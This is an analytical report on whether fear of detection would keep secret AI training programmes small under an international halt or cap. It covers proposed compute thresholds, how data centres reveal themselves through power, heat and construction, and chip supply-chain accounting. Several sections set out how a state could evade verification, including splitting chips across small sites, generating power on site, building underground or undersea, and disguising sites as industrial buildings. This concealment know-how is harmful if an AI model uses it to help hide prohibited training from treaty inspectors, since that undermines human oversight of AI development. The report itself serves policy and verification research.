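# Detection risk as a limit on the size of covert AI training programmes

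## The argument and the terms it needs

If governments agreed to ban large-scale AI training, someone might carry on in secret. Any proposal to halt or cap AI development has to address whether this could happen and how large the secret effort could get, because a country that suspects others of cheating has little reason to keep the rules itself. One answer is that a cheat could carry on but would have to stay small. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms in the world can make. The chips use megawatts of power, give off heat, and need buildings and staff. A developer who wanted to escape notice would therefore keep the programme small enough not to attract attention. According to this argument, a programme that small could not produce anything more capable than the systems that the rules let everyone else have openly.

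### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A modern AI system is built around a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions, that determine how it responds to a user's input. A training run sets those numbers. Computers process an enormous body of text or other data, compare the system's output with the output wanted, adjust every number slightly, and repeat. The size of a run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, called FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4 million billion billion operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

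Training on this scale happens in data centres, buildings that hold many computers with the power supply and cooling they need. Their chips vary in make and generation, so analysts convert them to a common unit. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the amount of hardware that matches one H100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Real runs achieve only part of that, and the calculations below assume half. At that rate, one chip would need more than sixty years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a thousand chips would need 23 days, and ten thousand would need a little over two days.

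The argument uses both the total computation in a training run and the speed at which it is done. Capability depends on the total, but an outsider might notice only the hardware, which sets the speed. A site can reach a larger total by running the same hardware for longer. A thousand H100-equivalents running for a year would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, several times the DeepSeek figure, without the site growing.

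### Where the proposals would draw the line

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) as a likely cause of human extinction. They and their colleagues have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Checking a run's total requires knowing what the chips are doing, so the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and by the arithmetic above they would take four years to reach the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues call the numbers guesses and say they set them low deliberately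 because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

Other proposals would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing an AI agreement and finds that four specify a threshold. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The last column of the table is calculated from the assumption already given.

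| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on hardware or processing speed | Time for 10,000 H100e to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100e | about 2 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | about 3 weeks |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 | about 6 years |
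| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 | about 6 years |

The strictest and loosest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, so what counts as a worrying secret programme depends on which one applies. Ten thousand hidden chips would exceed the strictest ceiling over a weekend. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the same chips could run for years before reaching it, although their owner would have needed a licence within the first month. Aguirre would also let an international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms.

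As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training appears to be in force. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the France-led declaration that Canada has joined as voluntary. Britain hopes to agree the "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports President Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

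### Who might run a covert programme

In this report, a covert programme is AI training that breaks a halt or cap and that its owners hide from whoever enforces the rules. Scher and colleagues expect the threat to come from countries outside the agreement and from member countries that back a secret project. A company might also try it alone, against its government's wishes.

A company has the hardest time hiding a covert programme. In a country that takes the agreement seriously, the authorities can demand reports, inspect premises, search electricity records and reward employees who come forward. When the violator is the state, it controls all these powers itself, and the people searching are foreigners. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by what each one requires. Satellites need nobody's permission. Aircraft and drones give a closer view but need access to the airspace, which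 a government can refuse, and monitoring power use requires the utility's cooperation. A state can therefore block some of the methods that would catch a company running a programme of the same size. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat sophisticated, well-funded states as the main threat that verification must address.

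A state faces different difficulties depending on whether it signs the agreement. A signatory can lawfully own large numbers of chips, but it has to declare them and accept inspections. A state that stays outside has no inspectors to deceive, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would face export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. It might also decide not to hide its programme, in which case detection risk would not limit it. The draft relies instead on sanctions against open defiance and, if those fail, on action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but they warn that this could change as governments recognise the technology's value.

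### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument that covert programmes must stay small and weak looks like this:

1. The capability of an AI system depends on the amount of computing that goes into it.
2. The more computing a programme uses, the larger its signatures, meaning the traces that an outsider can observe, such as power draw, waste heat, construction, chip orders and the movements of staff.
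3. Developers who fear detection therefore keep their programmes small.
4. Programmes of that size stay below the legal frontier, the most capable AI systems that the rules in force allow anyone to train or use.

The first premise describes how the field has advanced under its present methods, in which more computing has fairly dependably produced better systems. The main objection is that better algorithms also drive progress. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, they cut the arithmetic needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so a programme of fixed size keeps gaining capability. (Below, "algorithmic efficiency" means this yearly saving.) Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as hardware, which amounts to conceding that the premise will not hold for long if research continues.

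The second premise rests largely on physics. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest size that satellite images reliably reveal when nobody is trying to hide it. But most physical traces come from individual buildings rather than from the programme as a whole, so a developer who spreads the chips over many buildings may show very little at any one of them.

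The third premise moves the argument from engineering to motives. It needs two quantities: the probability that searchers would find a programme of a given size within a given time, and how much the developer would lose if they did. Together with what the developer hopes to gain, these determine the size limit, which is the largest programme the developer would choose to run. An obvious objection is that a government may accept a high risk of discovery and build a large programme anyway if it expects a mild punishment, or a decisive advantage if it succeeds. Technical work on verification often does not address what would deter a developer. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say openly that their analysis ends at detection and does not specify what response would be enough.

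The fourth premise is a comparison, and it can fail even if the other three hold, because strict rules also limit lawful developers and so lower the level a secret programme has to exceed.

The premises are also linked. If algorithms improve, a given capability needs fewer chips, and fewer chips leave smaller signatures, so the trend that weakens the first premise also weakens the second. The whole argument concerns hardware that the enforcers do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish chips diverted between the factory and a monitored site, chips that already existed when the agreement began and that nobody declared, and chips in a monitored facility that someone puts to forbidden use. Heat and construction are of little help in the last case because the enforcers already know about the building, so inspectors have to examine what the chips do.

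### Two frontiers

A covert programme competes with the legal frontier, the most capable systems that exist legally under a halt or cap. The unrestricted frontier is the most capable systems that would have existed without one. A hidden programme with ten thousand chips would almost certainly fall behind the unrestricted frontier, since companies free to build as they liked would be using many times as much hardware. But under a halt or cap those companies have stopped or slowed down, so the programme could be years behind the unrestricted frontier and still have the best AI in the world. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about hardware when they argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the world's stock.

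The legal frontier depends on how the rules treat existing systems. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans new training above 10^24 FLOP but lets people go on using current models, several of which took more than that. On the first day, the best lawful system would therefore be one trained before the ban. A covert programme could break the rule within days and still be far from matching that system. This supports the fourth premise considerably, but less so if the secret developer can start from an existing model and improve it, which takes much less computing than training a new one. The draft seems to account for this by setting a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model.

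Under a cap with licences, such as Aguirre's or Miotti's, the legal frontier would probably keep advancing, because licensed developers could keep training up to 10^27 FLOP with whatever methods they had by then. A covert programme would have to keep pace with them. If nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, a covert system below the legal frontier could still be dangerous.

### One site and a whole programme

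Most figures for what searchers can detect refer to a single facility. The 10-megawatt figure applies to one building or campus, as does the 16-chip rule, which limits how much hardware anyone may keep in one place. But capability depends on the total computing power the programme can use. Ten sites with a thousand H100-equivalents each make a programme of ten thousand if they can work on the same training run, while each site draws only about one megawatt.

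In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them side by side. Methods that let distant groups of chips share one run are called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in these methods to let many data centres act in effect as one. They add that a ban would push violators towards distributed training, because developers who are free to choose would build a few large sites, while someone hiding a run has a reason to spread it over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret sites, though they would have inspectors do both.

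## What a data centre shows from outside: power, heat and construction

Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat because they have no moving parts and store almost no energy. The light pulses that carry their results out through fibre cables take away almost no energy either. A data centre that draws ten megawatts must therefore remove about ten megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. Power draw and heat both rise in proportion to the number of chips.

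### From chips to megawatts

An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) add the ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and data switches that the chips need, and get a total of about 150 megawatts in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Scher and Thiergart get about 130 megawatts from Nvidia's specifications for a complete server.

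If 100,000 H100s draw 130 megawatts, each chip accounts for 1.3 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s draws 13 megawatts, one with 1,000 draws 1.3 megawatts, and one with 100 draws 130 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use one kilowatt per chip and so estimate 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The server figure leaves out cooling. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres, estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50% to the power a site needs. But sites are idle part of the time, and Epoch estimates that they use 60 to 80% of capacity on average. For 10,000 H100s, these two corrections give an average of between 9 and 16 megawatts, so 10 to 13 is a fair working range. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site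 in Epoch's database by computing power, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts before cooling. That is 0.85 kilowatts each, so ten megawatts can now run nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

### The size at which cooling stops standing out

From above, a building full of chips looks much like a warehouse or an office. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore focus on the cooling equipment beside it or on its roof, and ask how small that equipment must be to not look unusual.

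A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents has to remove 100 megawatts or more of heat, which requires cooling on the scale of a power station or a large factory. This takes long rows of cooling towers (large fan-topped units that release heat into the air, usually by evaporating water) or chillers (refrigerating machines). The site also needs its own substation, and hiding any of this would take great effort.

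At 10,000 H100-equivalents the equipment is the same kind, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers start to pay for themselves between 5 and 10 megawatts. The building, however, can be small, at about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten use US survey data to show that this combination is unusual. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of tall towers next to a modest building is therefore a good reason to look more closely, though a cooling tower beside a very large building would not be unusual.

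A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for one megawatt use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same machines. Central chillers serve only 3% of US commercial buildings, though these contain 19% of the floor space. Because there are several million commercial buildings, that 3% is still a great many places to check.

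A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units. 43% of US commercial buildings have units of that type, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing outside the container distinguishes it.

The table gives their ratings for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| Size of site | Power draw | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records |
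|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | about 100 MW | work | work | work |
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | work | work | work in part |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | fail | work in part | work in part |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | fail | fail | fail |

Aircraft are slightly better than satellites at detecting a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents because they can photograph the building from the side and resolve details a few centimetres across, but they can still photograph only the outside.

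The ratings drop sharply when Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the owner is hiding the site. All three methods then work only in part at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fail at 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most unconcealed sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that their chances fall quickly below that. They also conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say this second conclusion is less certain because they did not investigate concealment in depth.

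The second conclusion is the one that matters for a covert programme, and even the first gives limited reassurance under a strict ceiling. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which already passes for a supermarket or a hotel, could exceed the strictest proposed ceiling within a month. The same site would need about sixty years to reach the loosest, 10^27 FLOP, so physical searches that find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents would be much more useful under that ceiling.

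### Electricity records

Utilities record how much power each customer uses and when. A data centre's use is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use far more by day than by night. An investigator with access to these records could therefore pick out the steady loads and ask what each one is for.

How well this works depends on how many other customers look the same. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts of data centres from a 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated with 70% confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 had more than 0.1 megawatts, the load of about 100 H100s. They had no figure for one megawatt, so the number above that size could be anywhere between 1,325 and 30,000. They thought their count above 10 megawatts was probably too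 low, because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. It also predates much of the recent building boom.

Other electricity customers also have a flat load. US government energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. At one megawatt, the list also includes cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hotels, and at 100 kilowatts it includes millions of customers.

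At 10 megawatts, the records would give investigators a list of perhaps a few thousand addresses worldwide. A well-funded inspectorate might manage to visit them all, but most visits would find nothing of interest. Scher and Thiergart point out that more than 80% of the power used by data centres in 2024 was unrelated to AI, and that some of the buildings house classified government networks, which no state would readily open to foreigners. They think power is too weak a clue to be useful for finding a site of 5,000 H100s, which draws about as much as 5,500 American homes.

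Electricity records have the advantage of being independent of imagery, so a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse may still stand out by its electricity use. Checking both records and imagery leaves fewer candidate sites than checking either alone. Koopmanschap and Barten expect less from intercepting communications, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the building's internal network and the little that goes outside is easy to stop.

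### The classifier behind the 10-megawatt figure

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests on one piece of work, published by the researcher Joshua Clymer in 2025. He built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into those that show a data centre and those that do not, and compared its results with known sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

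Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen, so the result does not exclude a success rate of around 50%. The largest site the program missed had 3.2 megawatts, and the sample also contained no sites between that and 10 megawatts. The classifier's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. If it is near 4 megawatts, the smallest reliably visible site has about 4,000 H100-equivalents rather than 10,000.

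Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites the perfect score above 10 megawatts is based on, so it is unclear how reliable the score is. Ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74% at 95% confidence, and thirty out of thirty with a rate as low as about 90%. They also do not give a false alarm rate, which matters as much as the success rate in a search across a whole country, because the program would have to classify every large building, not only the data centres.

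Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number depends on a single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, though not to establish the smallest site that could be found. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than anyone who publishes. That seems right, but recognising a data centre in a picture is only part of finding one. Clymer could also look up the location and capacity of the sites, so the test provides little evidence about buildings whose owners have disguised them.

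### How analysts find data centres now

Epoch AI's database is the largest public attempt to find AI data centres, and it shows what a small civilian team can do. According to its *Methodology*, researchers look for candidates in news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then study each candidate using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements, and use models to estimate its power, computing capacity and cost.

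Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment has to stand outdoors, usually around the edge of the building or on its roof, according to a TechSpot article on the database. The researchers count the units, note their type and calculate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much electricity the site can use. Images don't show how fast the fans turn, so the researchers assume typical industry values. For xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

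Coverage has grown quickly. The database listed 13 of the largest American sites when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In the summer of 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten were working from a figure of 15% of the world's AI chips. By mid-September the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by late November it covered 96 sites. The increase presumably came more from extra work than from better instruments, which suggests that a larger team could cover well over 44%.

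But that percentage doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site. The 96 sites average 157 megawatts before cooling, more than ten times the size at which detection starts to fail. Nearly all of them belong to companies that announce their projects, apply for permits and talk to investors. Even companies that try to keep their projects secret tend not to hide them well. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers who operate for as long as they can through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, still identified more than 500 planned sites in the United States. A government hiding a programme would not announce it and could keep its own planning files closed. Epoch concedes, in remarks quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that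 some data centres will be too obscure for it to find and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained image analyst who worked on Epoch's project, gives a more sceptical view of satellites. It lists what to look for in images with a resolution of half a metre or better. The main hall is large, with a flat, pale roof. Substations are open grey lots full of thin steel frames. Backup generators form neat rows of narrow boxes, and cooling towers have big round fans. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

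The analyst adds so many exceptions that the list is more useful for confirming a suspected data centre than for finding an unknown one. The substation may be indoors in hot countries, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and some Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment. Power plants can be miles away, and a substation next door may serve someone else. The report concludes that even hyperscale data centres, which it defines as those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, may be impossible to identify from images alone without knowing where to look. It regards automatic detection as still mostly an idea.

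That conflicts with the statement that satellites reliably find anything above 10 megawatts. The two can be partly reconciled, because Clymer's result indicates that software can recognise a data centre when it has the right picture, while the Federation of American Scientists is concerned with finding that picture among millions. The second task is the relevant one for a covert programme. Koopmanschap and Barten come close to saying so when they describe satellites as a first filter that needs support from other methods.

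Most of this work relies on pictures of cooling equipment, and very little uses the heat itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared cameras could pick out buildings whose temperature hardly changes between day and night, because the chips inside run constantly. Until recently, civilian thermal satellites were too coarse for this. Landsat 8, for instance, resolves about 100 metres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, resolves 3.5 metres, which is enough to tell neighbouring buildings apart. The Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research, so how much it would add is still uncertain.

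### Construction

A data centre site changes visibly during construction but little from month to month afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an observer can follow, in order: clearing the ground, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, roofing and cladding, and installing the cooling equipment and substations. A project usually takes 18 to 30 months, though GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wider range in Epoch's records, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. A satellite that passes every few days therefore has a hundred or more chances to photograph the work, clouds permitting.

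The report follows one case in detail, a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced yards with vehicles and materials, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In October, free images with a resolution of only ten metres showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. Images taken during construction can also show the layout of the foundations, which gives some idea of how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

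In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov could detect the start of construction at nineteen sites in the same free ten-metre images. Fourteen showed a substantial loss of plant cover. However, he already knew where the sites were. Many other construction projects also begin with clearing land, and early images rarely show what is being built. The cooling equipment and substations that would identify a data centre are installed near the end of construction.

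Construction can also be examined after the fact, because satellite companies keep old images, which are easier to get on the public market than new ones. If an informant names a building, investigators can look through several years of images to see what went into it. This makes construction more useful for checking a lead than the finished site's appearance would suggest.

Monitoring for construction after an agreement takes effect would miss a site that a government had already completed, although archived images might still show the work. Smaller data centres may need no new building, since they can occupy part of an existing office block or factory. Construction is therefore a strong sign of large new sites but a poor sign of sites with a few thousand chips, which a cautious developer would probably choose.

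### Sites with their own power

If a data centre generates its own electricity on site, that power does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and add that on-site generation may become less suspicious as governments encourage data centres to supply their own electricity. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, which produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. The US Navy alone has at least a hundred. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily.

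Generators can also be detected from outside. A simple gas turbine converts less than half of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a site that runs on one gives off more than twice as much heat as the same site on the grid. It also needs fuel, exhaust stacks and air intakes. At the first Colossus site, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Local residents complained, and the company began to remove the extra ones. This is one of the few documented cases in which outsiders caught an AI company exceeding a limit by looking at its equipment from above, though the site's location was public and the country allowed such flights and had a free press.

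### Underground and underwater

Putting a data centre underground hides the building but does not remove the heat. Rock conducts heat poorly, so 100 megawatts of heat produced in a mine has to leave through air shafts or water and be released at the surface. Excavation also produces spoil and traffic, but Teague and colleagues point out that innocent mining and civil engineering projects do too.

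Intelligence agencies already have sensors that can detect underground construction by picking up machinery vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, because they have to be near the site, and note that an owner can dampen vibration. Scher and Thiergart add that the sensors may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. Neither pair estimates how large an underground site would have to be to become detectable, which is probably the largest gap in the published work on physical signatures.

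Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed without being noticed. Small underwater data centres already exist. Between 2018 and 2020 Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off the coast of Orkney. The cylinder used 240 kilowatts, and its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial modules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai. The Shanghai site was drawing 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

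Power and cooling are manageable for an undersea data centre, but repairs are a severe problem. Undersea cables already carry more than a gigawatt, and cold water is an excellent coolant. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, however, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many faults require a technician to unplug a part, clean it and put it back. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this would still take a lot of money and time.

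Finding such a site once it was running would be difficult. The waste heat warms the water that flows past, and the rise in temperature is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released per second, c the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree (about 4.2 million joules), v the speed of the water, w the width of the site across the flow, and d the depth over which the heat mixes. Teague and colleagues work through a case in calm fresh water, with 150 megawatts released over a width of 300 metres into water that is 35 metres deep and moves at half a centimetre per second. The temperature rises by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C if the heat stays in the top ten metres, as it may in summer. Sea temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable regions, so a thermal satellite might notice the warming in a lake or a sheltered bay. In ordinary coastal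 currents, which are many times faster, it shrinks into the natural variation.

Sound carries somewhat better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the site's hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Most of that range lies inside a state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so foreign searchers would need permission or a covert operation. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so searchers would have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm the source.

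The better opportunity to detect an undersea site comes during installation. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their submarine yards are the most likely source of large pressure-proof hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. Satellites can monitor the yards and track the ships, including those that switch off their transponders. After installation, frequent repairs would keep bringing vessels back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that a determined state could build such a site but would probably attract attention while doing so, and would have little reason to choose the sea when easier options exist on land.

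The easiest option they identify is to put the data centre inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Equipment arrives in normal lorries, staff come and go as they would at any other plant, and technicians can reach every cable. At 100,000 H100-equivalents, the building would still need the power and cooling of a heavy industrial plant, so searchers would see that something large was there but might not be able to tell what it was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore pairs satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, and would also ask the makers of specialised data centre components who has been buying them. If the site were a tenth of that size, inspectors would have to choose among many more factories with similar power use.

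## Chip purchases and the count of missing chips

Enforcers who can't find a hidden data centre can still count chips. If they know how many AI chips factories have made and where most of them are, the remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding. Splitting up the hardware makes its heat and power draw harder to detect, but it doesn't change the number missing from the count, which is the same whether a thousand chips are in one warehouse or spread over ten basements. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres, and a count covers both.

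In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors first establish where the chips are on a starting date, using owners' declarations, visits and factory records. After that, cameras in the data centres or security features in the chips have to show that the chips have not moved. For example, a chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the time its replies took would limit how far it could be from each server. Visits and cameras could start at once, but Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before this kind of location check would work, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

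### Where the supply chain narrows

An AI chip starts as a pattern of circuits on a silicon wafer. Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the world's most advanced processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only three firms that produce this memory. Finally, a packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale or quality in 2026.

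Because so few firms are involved, enforcers could check the firms' records against each other. If the memory makers had shipped enough memory for twelve million chips and the packaging plants declared only ten million, the firms would have to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public attempt at this kind of accounting, which estimates how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. Enforcers would need details of each chip design to make the comparison because, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes, designs can differ widely in their memory, their size and the share of chips that work after manufacture.

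### Subtracting the chips that have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's ownership data to estimate how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million chips made, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to all other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They do not show how they reach that number.

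The figures are described as chips but appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses that unit, comparing chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Adding its separate estimates for xAI and for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, to the five companies' total gives almost exactly 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

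| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| China, without smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| All others | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

The number of physical chips is lower than the number of H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents were about 520,000 chips, and the difference is larger for newer models. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An inspector who read 20.2 million as a count of physical chips would be looking for millions of chips that don't exist.

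The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock of chips has grown quickly since. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add more computing power than all earlier years together, and the untraced amount would grow in proportion unless tracing improved.

The production figure is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers dedicated AI chips from five designers: Nvidia since 2022, Google since 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei since 2024. Epoch thinks these account for the large majority of AI computing, but the data omit gaming graphics cards, older chips, chips from smaller makers, and stock that manufacturers have not yet sold. Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

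### Untraced chips, hidden chips and unknown addresses

A chip is untraced if Epoch cannot name its owner from public information, and there is usually an ordinary explanation. Epoch's "other" group includes dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and firms building national AI capacity in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. It also includes Tesla, which has told investors that it owns 120,000 H100-equivalents. An authority that could demand sales records would presumably identify the owners of most of these chips fairly soon.

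Epoch has no such records, so it estimates chip counts from revenue. Nvidia reports that roughly half of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Financial analysts estimate how that half divides among them, with Microsoft at about 21% of the total, and Epoch converts each share of revenue into chips. The results are less exact than they look. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" group. The error had inflated the group by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten guess are unaccounted for worldwide.

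Epoch's data on who owns the chips do not show where they are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation, Epoch could identify the owner of 78% of the world's AI computing but the building for only 15%. Customs records narrow the search to a country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

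Knowing who owns the chips is least useful when the owner answers to a government that is hiding the programme. Outsiders may also not know who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a scheme that identifies customers.

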